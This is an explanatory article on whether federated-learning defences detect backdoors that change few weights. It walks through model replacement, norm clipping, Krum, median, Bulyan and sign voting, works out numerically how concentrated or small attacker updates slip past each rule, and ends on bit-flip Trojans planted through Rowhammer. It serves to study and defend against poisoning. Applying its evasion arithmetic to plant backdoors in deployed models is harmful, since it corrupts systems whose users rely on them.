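# Can federated learning defences detect backdoors that change only a few weights?

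## Federated learning, backdoors and the meaning of a small change

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on private data that stays with many separate participants, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes into the next version of the model. Because every client directly influences the shared model, a malicious one can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that produces the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and normal output otherwise. Some attackers plant backdoors while changing very little of the model, and whether a server can notice such a small change depends a good deal on what "small" means.

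### One round of training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the gradual adjustment of those numbers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the federated version at Google. At the start of a round the server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current weights, $w_t$. Each sampled client runs ordinary training on its own examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with its own version of the weights. It then reports its update, the difference between that version and the $w_t$ it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it as

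$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of sampled clients, $\Delta_k$ the update from client $k$, $n_k$ the number of examples that client holds, and $\eta$ a server learning rate that sets how far the model moves in one round. Many experiments on backdoors drop the $n_k$ and count all updates equally. The reason, which Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, spell out, is that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence just by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

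Averaging dilutes any one client's change. Suppose ten clients count equally, $\eta$ is 1, and one client sends an update that raises a weight by 0.20 while the other nine leave it unchanged. The weight in the global model then rises by 0.02.

Honest clients' updates differ from one another because their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn at random from the same source. Data on phones are not IID, since each phone holds what one person typed or photographed, which is not representative of the population. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of federated learning. Experimenters imitate it by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. They also use datasets with natural divisions, such as the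 handwriting collection FEMNIST, where each writer is a client.

### What a backdoor does, and who can measure it

In *BadNets*, the standard image example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a centrally trained network for recognising American traffic signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network then classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the mislabelled pictures. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

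The first of those percentages is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model $f$ assigns to the attacker's target class. The second is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. With $X^*$ for the triggered inputs, $y_t$ for the target class and $D$ for a set of ordinary labelled inputs,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}.$$

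An attacker wants both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate to be high, since nobody deploys a model that fails its ordinary tests. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that a defender cannot compute the attack success rate, because only the attacker knows which inputs carry the trigger. Researchers can report it because they planted the backdoor themselves.

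The trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally, such as green paint on a car, rather than something added, such as a sticker. The attacker then does not have to alter the input when the model is in use.

### Model replacement, and why defenders looked at size

A client that merely trains on poisoned data achieves little under FedAvg. The honest updates dilute its contribution, and later rounds wear away what is left. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, got round this with a piece of arithmetic which they called model replacement. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker would like the server to end up with. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel one another out, so the attacker can more or less ignore them. If the server's rule multiplies each update by $1/\gamma$, the attacker multiplies its own by $\gamma$ beforehand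 and sends $\gamma(X - w_t)$. Then

$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t + \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\gamma\,(X - w_t) = X.$$

Their main image test used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 participants, ten of whom the server sampled in each round. The server divided each update by 100, so the attacker's scaling factor $\gamma$ was 100. The backdoor made the model classify certain cars as birds, such as those with racing stripes. One attacker taking part in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent. The rate declined gradually over later rounds, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Poisoning the data without scaling up the update failed completely in the same single-round test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, one who controlled 1 per cent of the participants did as well with model replacement as one who controlled 20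 per cent did with data poisoning.

The norm of an update is its length as a vector, $\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$. Multiplying an update by 100 makes its norm 100 times as large, which is easy to notice, so the norm was the first thing for a server to check.

Sun and colleagues tested limits on the norm of client updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, and an attacker was present in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. When the server limited all updates to a norm of 3, the attack failed and performance on the main task hardly suffered. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack. The limit of 3 is tight because the server averages the 30 updates. An attacker must multiply its backdoor update by 30 to survive the averaging, so the update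 can have a norm of at most 0.1 before scaling.

That result is encouraging, especially because the attacker knew the norm limit and trained to stay within it. But Sun and colleagues doubted that their attack was the best possible under such a limit, and *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presented one that gets past it by anticipating what other clients will send. The paper still describes a norm limit as necessary against crude attacks like model replacement, and reports that other aggregation rules stop its own attack.

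An attacker can also look for a backdoor that needs a smaller change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts the next word. Making it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of norm 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes" lowered the required norm to 26.7, and changing the target to the rarer word "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

The limit is hard to set because the size of honest updates varies between datasets. In the experiments of *FTA* (2023), which tested an attack with adaptable triggers, honest updates had a norm of about 1.2 on FEMNIST at round 10 and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The server based its limit on the average norm in each round. This stopped earlier attacks on Fashion-MNIST but not on FEMNIST, where the larger honest updates let attackers make larger changes.

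Odd behaviour is also an unreliable sign of malice, because honest clients can produce it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 further rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91 per cent accurate, and 28 of the 100 participants at least once returned a local model with 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. A server that discards all unusual models will exclude many honest clients with unusual data, and federated learning exists largely to learn from such clients.

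### Four ways to count a change

A modification budget limits how much of the model an attacker changes. It can be the number of bits flipped in the stored numbers, the number of weights altered, the number of layers (successive stages of the network) touched, or a norm of the change. These budgets are not interchangeable, though people easily confuse them.

In a network with 2.7 million weights, the size of the one in the CIFAR-10 tests above, adding 0.001 to every weight produces a change with a norm of about 1.64. Adding 1.64 to a single weight produces a change with the same norm. A server that checks only norms cannot distinguish the two, even though one changes a single weight and the other changes all 2.7 million. The number of flipped bits doesn't determine the size of a change either. If each weight is stored as an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step,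 while flipping the highest moves it by 128.

A limit on flipped bits also limits how many weights and layers an attacker can change. Each bit belongs to one weight and each weight to one layer, so an attacker who may flip ten bits can alter at most ten weights in at most ten layers. But a limit on layers may barely limit the number of weights. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the table that turns words into vectors holds 94 per cent of all the weights, so an attacker who changes only that layer could still change nearly the whole model.

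A change to only a few weights is not suspicious in itself, because honest clients in the same model adjust only the vectors of words that occur in their own text.

Whether a backdoor changes only a few weights also depends on the baseline. An update is the difference between a client's trained model and the global model, and honest training usually changes most of the weights at least slightly. If an attacker trains honestly and then alters 1 per cent of the weights, the update will usually still include changes to most of them. The server has no copy of the honestly trained model to subtract from the altered one.

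Attackers have also had reasons other than concealment for changing only part of the model. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats such "partially poisoning" attacks as a separate class. They all aim to make the backdoor last by placing it in weights that the main task does not need or that honest clients rarely change.

### Where the change enters

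The changes discussed so far arrive in a client's update, which the server can compare with updates from other clients. Many designs prevent this comparison by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server can then neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

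An attacker can also edit a model that already exists, by tampering with a file in an online repository or flipping bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Gu and colleagues tried a direct edit of this kind. They had found three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20. A second user then retrained the last layers for Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the trigger was 45.1 per cent, against 61.6 per cent without the multiplication. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent. Aggregation rules (the formulas by which a server combines updates) are irrelevant to such edits because no client sends an update, so even a defence that works perfectly on updates can leave a stored model unprotected.

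### Detecting, suppressing, certifying

Sun and colleagues describe two ways a defender who sees the updates can use a norm limit $M$. The server can reject any update longer than $M$, which is detection because it singles out a particular update as malicious, rightly or wrongly. Or it can clip, dividing each update by $\max(1, \|\Delta\|/M)$, so that long updates shrink to length $M$ and short ones pass unchanged. Clipping is suppression, which may lower the attack success rate without identifying the attacker or establishing whether there was one. Neither method affects an attacker who knows $M$ and stays below it, but an honest client whose update exceeds $M$ loses its whole contribution under rejection and only part of it under clipping.

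A defence can also test the global model as a whole. Andreina and colleagues propose a scheme in which randomly chosen clients test each new global model on their own data, compare its errors in each class with those of earlier models, and vote on whether to keep it. The scheme is compatible with secure aggregation and can detect a poisoned model without identifying the client responsible. In tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, it detected up to 100 per cent of the attacks, with a false positive rate below 5 per cent. However, it relies on the backdoor changing the model's errors on ordinary data, so it might miss one designed carefully enough to avoid this.

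In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) link the choice of defence to the size of the change, which they measure as $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. They argue that methods that reject or restrain outliers work well when $\delta$ is large. When it is small, the server does better to accept the updates and then briefly retrain the global model on clean data, which erases a weakly planted backdoor. An attacker facing only one kind of defence can choose a $\delta$ that it handles poorly. In their experiments, attacks designed this way broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, while their best combinations of the two kinds of defence remained effective in every setting they tested.

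Retraining requires the server to hold clean data, 2,000 images in one of Fenaux and colleagues' set-ups. Dao and colleagues reject that assumption as contrary to the privacy that federated learning promises, but Fenaux and colleagues reply that a trusted client, public data or volunteers could supply the data. For attacks on few weights, the way Fenaux and colleagues measure the size of a change matters more. Their $\delta$ is a norm, so a "small" attack may alter every weight slightly, while an attack that alters a few weights by a lot counts as large.

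Certification, the most ambitious response, proves that a prediction cannot change as long as the attack stays within a stated limit. The proof applies only to the measure of change in which the limit is set. For example, a guarantee against every change of norm up to 1 covers changes spread over all the weights and changes confined to a single weight, but it does not cover one flipped bit that moves a weight by 2.

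## How common aggregation rules treat a change to few weights

Aggregation rules, like certificates, depend on how they measure a change. Krum compares whole updates by the distance between them, the median compares the clients' values for one weight at a time, clipping uses only an update's length, and sign voting uses only the direction in which each client moves a weight. A change to a few weights may stand out by one of these measures but not by another. Applying the same attack to every rule is the easiest way to show this.

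### One attack in numbers

Suppose ten clients, one of them an attacker, train a model with one million weights, and their updates count equally. An honest update has norm 1, so a typical entry is about 0.001 in size ($\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.001^2} = 1$). The attacker trains honestly and then raises 100 weights by a further 0.05, fifty times the size of a typical entry. This change has norm $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. If it is at right angles to the honest updates, the squared norms add, and the attacker's whole update has norm $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$.

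The direction of the update changes little too. The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the cosine between the attacker's update and the honest update it would otherwise have sent is $1/1.12$, or 0.89. Defences such as FLAME and AlignIns use direction as evidence, but the server never receives that honest update to compare against, and honest clients with different data may easily differ from each other by more than this.

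Averaging, however, leaves a change of only 0.005 per weight. An attacker who needs the full 0.05 can send the same update in ten or more rounds and hope that honest training does not undo the change in between. To reach 0.05 in one round, the attacker must send an update that raises each of the 100 weights by 0.5. The altered part then has norm 5, the whole update has norm 5.1, and the cosine falls to 0.20, which makes the update easy to detect.

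Clipping to norm 1 divides this long update by 5.1. This leaves each altered weight raised by 0.098, which averaging reduces to about 0.01, a fifth of what the attacker wanted. The longer update is still more effective than the modest one, which leaves only 0.0045 per weight after clipping and averaging. Concentrating the change also helps the attacker, because an update confined to $k$ weights can move each of them by $1/\sqrt{k}$ under a limit of 1. That is 0.001 each for all million weights, 0.1 each for 100 weights, and 1 for a single weight.

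A limit of 1 is realistic. *DOPA* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack by a single client, uses limits of 1.0 and 0.1 in its tests. In the example, tightening the limit to 0.1 would achieve little by itself, because honest updates would also shrink tenfold. The altered part would stay the same size relative to the honest part, and training would slow down.

The number of altered weights is a poor guide to the norm of the update. Flipping the sign of a weight $w$ changes it by $2|w|$. If an attacker flips 10,000 weights (one per cent of the model) and each has size 0.02, each changes by 0.04 and the flips add a norm of $0.04 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 4$. If the weights have size 0.0005 instead, the flips add a norm of only 0.1, and the norm of the whole update grows from 1 to 1.005. A norm limit would catch the first attack but have no effect on the second, although both change the same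 number of weights.

### Clipping and noise in practice

Tests of clipping give mixed results. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a norm limit of 10 cut the success rate of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 90 to 26 per cent without harming the main task. With the same limit, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Text models may be harder to defend because few honest clients update the weights that make up the vectors of rare words.

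*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) exploits the embedding vectors of rare words. The server clipped updates to a norm of 0.5, the tightest limit that did not damage ordinary performance. This weakened the backdoor slightly during training, but by the end it worked nearly as well as without clipping. The paper attributes this to the poisoning affecting only the rare-word vectors. Tighter limits did weaken the backdoor, but also reduced ordinary performance.

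Servers can also add random noise after clipping, a weak form of differential privacy (a technique that hides any one participant's contribution). In the tests of Sun and colleagues, a norm limit of 5 failed on its own but mitigated the attack once a little Gaussian noise was added. Blurring a concentrated change with noise does more harm to the main task, because the server does not know which 100 weights the attacker raised. To blur a rise of 0.005, it would have to add noise of about that size to all million weights, and that noise would have norm 5, at least five times the norm of the averaged honest update. This is consistent with the rare-word results, in which the backdoor still worked about 75 per cent of the time with twice the noise that the main task could tolerate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their attack greatly reduced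 accuracy on the main task.

### Distances between whole updates

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers participants who may send anything, which distributed computing calls Byzantine. It proves that a single attacker who knows the other updates can completely control an average, or any other fixed weighted sum, by solving for the update that produces the result it wants. Two attackers can also defeat a rule that chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends a very distant update, which shifts the centre of the group, and the other sends an update at the shifted centre.

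Their answer, Krum, leaves the distant updates out of the comparison. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, the server gives each update $\Delta_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The method requires $n > 2f + 2$.

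In the example, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. Suppose the clients' data are so diverse that honest updates are at right angles to one another. Any two honest updates are then a squared distance of 2 apart, so each honest client scores 14. The attacker's modest update is at squared distance 2.25 from each honest one and scores 15.75, while the version with 0.5 per weight scores 189. In both cases Krum picks an honest update, which removes the backdoor but also discards the updates of the other eight honest clients.

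The attacker can do better by skipping the honest training and sending zeros everywhere except for the 0.05 in its 100 weights. The squared distance to each honest update is then $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, and the attacker's score of 8.75 is lower than the honest clients' 13.25, so Krum picks the attacker's update. Because Krum uses only that update, all 100 weights rise by the full 0.05, ten times as much as under averaging. The attack works because, when honest updates point in many directions, an update close to zero is nearer to all of them than they are to one another. It fails once the honest updates are similar enough, which in this example means their cosines with one another exceed 0.375. Krum does not count non-zero entries, but a server that did would immediately notice the attacker's 999,900 zeros.

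Krum's guarantee does not cover data this diverse. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates all come from one distribution and vary little around their mean. For ten clients and one attacker, their condition requires the typical deviation from the mean to be less than about a fifth of the mean's length. Honest updates that meet this condition are nearly parallel, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.96.

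Multi-Krum discards fewer honest updates than Krum because it averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 9$ in the example, it drops only the attacker if all honest updates have norm 1. But if one honest client has unusual data and sends an update of norm 1.5, that client scores 22.75 and the attacker scores 15.75. Multi-Krum then excludes the honest client and keeps the attacker, whose alteration remains in the average at about 0.0056 per altered weight.

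Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower variant that recomputes the scores after each pick, and left the simpler version open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give a bound for the simpler version. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates, and bound the largest value this ratio can take. For ten clients and one attacker, the upper bound is about 6.6 for Krum and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m = 9$. Multi-Krum's smaller bound agrees with the preference for it that Bareilles and colleagues find among practitioners. But the bound is relative to the honest variance, so it permits a larger error as clients' data diverge. It also covers only the distance between whole vectors, so the error could be spread over a million weights or concentrated in one.

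### How far a single weight can move

That gap is the subject of El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. Honest updates differ slightly in every weight, and a distance adds these differences up. If the normal spread in one weight is $\sigma$ and the model has $d$ weights, two honest updates are a distance of the order of

$$\sqrt{d \times \sigma^2} = \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

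apart. A rule that accepts honest updates has to tolerate distances of that size. An attacker can therefore stay close to the honest updates in all weights but one and spend the whole tolerance on that one, which it can move by about $\sqrt{d}$ times the normal spread.

With a million weights and a spread of 0.001, a single weight can move by about 1, a thousand times the spread. This matches the Krum calculation above, where an attacker's update that was zero everywhere else could have a value of almost 1 in one weight and still be selected. If the attacker changes $k$ weights, each can move by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$. For 100 weights this is 0.1, so the attacker's 0.05 is within the limit. The limit also grows with the size of the model. With 100 million weights, a single weight can move by 10,000 times the spread.

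The argument establishes how much an attacker can change, but not that the change makes a useful backdoor. In their experiments, El Mhamdi and colleagues used this freedom to ruin the model, which is easier than adding a hidden behaviour while keeping everything else working. Still, the argument shows that a whole-vector distance is not sufficient protection against few-weight attacks, because an attacker who needs to change fewer weights can move each one further.

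### One weight at a time

The remedy is to compare the clients' values separately for each weight. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two ways of doing so. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each weight and averages what remains:

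$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1 - 2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x,$$

where $U_k$ contains the values left for weight $k$. The two rules take a different set of clients' values for every weight, so the result need not resemble any one client's update.

On each of the 100 altered weights, the server in the example receives nine honest values of about 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative, and one value near 0.05. The outlier moves the median from the middle honest value to the midpoint between it and the next higher one. If the honest values follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, this shift averages about 0.00014. A trimmed mean that removes one value at each end discards the outlier and the lowest honest value, which shifts the result by about 0.0002. Under either rule, the result is the same whether the attacker sends 0.05, 0.5 or 500. Even if honest training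 did nothing to reverse the change, the attacker would need about 350 rounds to raise a weight by 0.05 under the median.

Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed to counter their own attack, combines both kinds of comparison. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time removing the chosen update from the pool, until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. With ten clients and one attacker, it selects eight updates and averages six values per weight. The attacker's update may well be selected, since its norm of 1.12 is unremarkable, but its value of 0.05 on each of the 100 weights is far from the median, so the averaging leaves it out. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that how far an attacker can shift any one weight no longer grows with the size of the model. Bulyan needs at least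 $4f + 3$ clients, so it tolerates a smaller share of attackers than Krum or the median.

A cruder comparison uses only the signs of the entries in each update and ignores their size. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) treats the sign of each entry in a client's update as a vote of $+1$ or $-1$ on that weight, and the server adds up the votes. If the total falls short of a threshold $\theta$, the server multiplies the learning rate for that weight by $-1$, which moves the weight in the opposite direction to the averaged update. The threshold must apply to the absolute value of the total, since ten votes to lower a weight show as much agreement as ten votes to raise it.

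Suppose $\theta = 4$ in the example and each honest vote on the 100 altered weights is a coin toss. The vote totals then fall short of the threshold on about 66 weights, and the server moves those by 0.005 in the opposite direction. On the other 34, enough clients happen to agree, and the attacker's change of 0.005 goes through. This happens even on some weights that most honest clients voted to lower, because the vote decides only whether to reverse the average, and the attacker's large value dominates the average. Sign voting therefore needs a separate limit on size. One can be added because sign voting adjusts only the learning rate and works with any aggregation rule.

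The table shows how much of the increase in each altered weight remains in the global model after one round. For Krum and Multi-Krum, it includes the cases described above in which they select the attacker's update.

| Rule | What it compares | Left of a rise of 0.05 | Left of a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Nothing | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Clipping to norm 1 | Length of each update | 0.0045 | 0.01 |
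| Krum | Distance between whole updates | 0 or 0.05 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = 9$ | Distance between whole updates | 0 or 0.0056 | 0 |
| Median | Values for one weight | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.1$ | Values for one weight | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Bulyan | Whole distance, then values for one weight | At most about 0.0002 | At most about 0.0002 |
| Sign voting with averaging, $\theta = 4$ | Signs for one weight | 0.005 or −0.005 | 0.05 or −0.05 |

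### When honest clients disagree

The coordinate-wise rules do well in the example because the honest values for each weight lie close together. Yin and colleagues assume this too, because all clients in their analysis draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the trimmed mean has an error of the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{q} + 1/\sqrt{qn}$, where $\alpha$ is the malicious share of the $n$ clients and $q$ is the number of examples each client holds. The first term is the attackers' influence, which shrinks as clients collect more data. No method can achieve a lower order of error on strongly convex problems, but training neural networks is not a strongly convex problem.

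With non-IID data, giving each client more examples does not remove the differences between honest clients, because they are learning different things. The shift an attacker can cause grows in proportion to these differences. If honest values for a weight have a spread of 0.01 rather than 0.001, a single attacker among ten clients can shift the median by 0.0014 rather than 0.00014, and the attacker can choose weights on which honest clients disagree. Several attackers can reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers add −4 and −2, which makes the median of the five values −0.1. As expected, the median lies within the honest range, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean.

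These rules also discard honest information that only a few clients have. If nine phones leave the vector of a rare word unchanged and the tenth adjusts it, the median change to each entry is zero. This blocks a backdoor hidden in that vector, which clipping let through, but it also blocks the update of an honest user who is the only one to write the word. Sign voting is harsher, because one vote falls short of any threshold above 1 and the server then moves the vector in the opposite direction to the honest user's update. The server can't tell the attacker from the honest user by the values submitted for these weights, since in both cases one client changes them and the other nine don't.

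### Many small changes

An attacker can also avoid being an outlier on any weight. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measure the available room in standard deviations of the honest values for each weight. A group of $m$ attackers among $n$ clients can take control of the median if enough honest clients happen to lie further out than the group does. The number it needs is

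$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m,$$

and the normal distribution then gives the largest deviation $z$ at which about $s$ honest values will still lie beyond the attackers'. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, $s$ is 2 and $z$ is 1.75. The attackers do not have to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the mean and spread from honest training on their own data.

For the lone attacker among ten, the formula gives $s = 5$ and $z = 0$, which leaves no room to deviate. With four attackers among ten, $z$ would be 0.84. But a single malicious update can be enough against Krum, because Krum uses only one update.

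To plant a backdoor, the attackers train on triggered examples with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, then clip any weight still outside it. Baruch and colleagues tested this with 12 attackers among 51 clients and a range of only 0.2 standard deviations. The trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about a million weights, the attack success rate was 80.7 per cent under the trimmed mean, 84.3 under Bulyan and 95.1 under Krum, compared with 7.3 under plain averaging. Clean accuracy fell from 59.6 per cent without an attack to between 51.9 and 55.6 under the three robust rules.

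Averaging did best because it diluted the attackers' contribution with that of 39 honest clients. The other rules discarded honest values as outliers and kept the malicious ones, which were all identical and close to the centre. After Bulyan's first step, the attackers could make up almost half of the selected updates. Averaging is still not a reliable defence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the backdoor succeeded against it every time when Baruch and colleagues allowed changes of a full standard deviation and gave the backdoor more weight in training.

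The clients in these tests had IID data, and nearly a quarter of them were malicious. Baruch and colleagues argue that non-IID data would make attacks even easier, because the defences rely on honest clients resembling one another, but they did not test this.

Theory suggests the same weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the spread of honest updates in any direction is at most $\sigma$. If a share $\epsilon$ of clients is malicious, the median and the trimmed mean can be wrong by about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$ in total, where $d$ is the number of weights, while the best rules keep the error to about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. An attacker can build up the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ from small errors in all the weights when the rule is coordinate-wise, whereas under a distance rule the attacker can concentrate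 that factor in one weight.

An attacker limited to a few weights cannot use this second route. If a coordinate-wise rule limits each weight's change to 0.001, changing all one million weights still produces an update with a norm of 1, but changing 100 produces a norm of only 0.01. Against such rules, an attack on a few weights can succeed only if the attacker finds weights where very small changes are enough or where honest clients differ widely.

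## Backdoors made by flipping bits in a stored model

An attacker who can alter a model in memory can bypass the aggregation rule. Each weight is stored as a string of bits, and flipping one bit can change the weight more than a coordinate-wise median would allow in hundreds of rounds. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers cut the number of flips needed for a backdoor from dozens to one. Later tests on real memory chips suggest that more are needed in practice.

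### What one flip does to a weight

Many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which the computer multiplies by a step size that all weights in a layer share. With bits $b_7$ to $b_0$, each 0 or 1, the integer is

$$-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i\, b_i.$$

The number 5 is 00000101 in this notation, and flipping the top bit turns it into −123. With a step size of 0.01, the weight falls from 0.05 to −1.23. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses a scheme in which the largest weight in a layer corresponds to 127. A single flip can therefore move a weight by at most slightly more than the largest weight in its layer.

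Models in 32-bit floating point have no such ceiling. One bit $s$ gives the sign, eight bits form an exponent $e$, and 23 bits form a fraction $m$:

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right).$$

The weight 0.75 is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, so its stored exponent is 126. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.75. Flipping the lowest exponent bit raises the exponent to 127 and doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the top exponent bit raises it to 254, which makes the weight about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ and would almost certainly wreck the model. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only 0.00000006.

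Increasing a weight can create a backdoor if the trigger produces a large output from the neuron attached to it. In the last layer, each class's score is a weighted sum of neuron outputs. Suppose a flip doubles the weight between one neuron and the target class from 0.75 to 1.5. The flip raises the class's score by only 0.075 when the neuron outputs 0.1 on an ordinary picture, but by 7.5 when the trigger drives the output to 10, which may be enough to decide the classification. Rakin and colleagues designed their trigger this way, so their backdoor depends on the input as well as the changed weights.

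### From 84 flips to one

The Targeted Bit Trojan attack altered ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights occupy 88 million bits. After 84 bits were flipped in 24 weights of the last layer, the model assigned 91.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger to the target class. But accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9 to 82.3 per cent, a loss that a routine test would reveal. Keeping clean accuracy at 89.1 per cent required flipping 413 bits.

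Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, wrote the budget into the problem itself. If $b$ is the original string of bits and $\hat b$ the altered one, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat b}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\hat b) + \lambda\, L_{\text{clean}}(\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_H(b, \hat b) \le k.$$

The first term is small when the attack works, and the second is small when the model still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The distance $d_H$ counts the bits that differ, and $k$ is the maximum number of flips allowed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack needed an average of 7.37 flips to make ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen picture. This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited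 Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a trigger and optimised it together with the bits, which reduced the average to 3.4 flips.

The trigger alone can account for most of the success rate in such attacks. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the usual visible square with faint noise and slight shifts of the pixels. With 12 flips, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 94.1 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but a trigger optimised without any flips already reached 90.9 per cent, so the flips added about three percentage points. On ImageNet, ten flips raised the rate from 70.5 to 95.2 per cent. A pattern that fools an unaltered model is an adversarial example rather than a backdoor, and repairing the weights does not stop it. A very low flip count can therefore reflect a strong trigger, and is weak evidence that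 a backdoor is easy to plant in the weights.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flipped bits to one with an attack called OneFlip, which works on models with 32-bit floating-point weights. Its success rate averaged 99.6 per cent across networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents a one-bit attack on models with integer weights, where a flip can change a weight less.

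### What real memory permits

The method usually proposed for flipping the chosen bits is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Repeatedly accessing one row disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip bits there, so a program can change data it has no permission to write. The attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine as the model, for example on a shared cloud server, and has to know the model's weights. The second condition is easy to meet in federated learning because every sampled client receives the weights.

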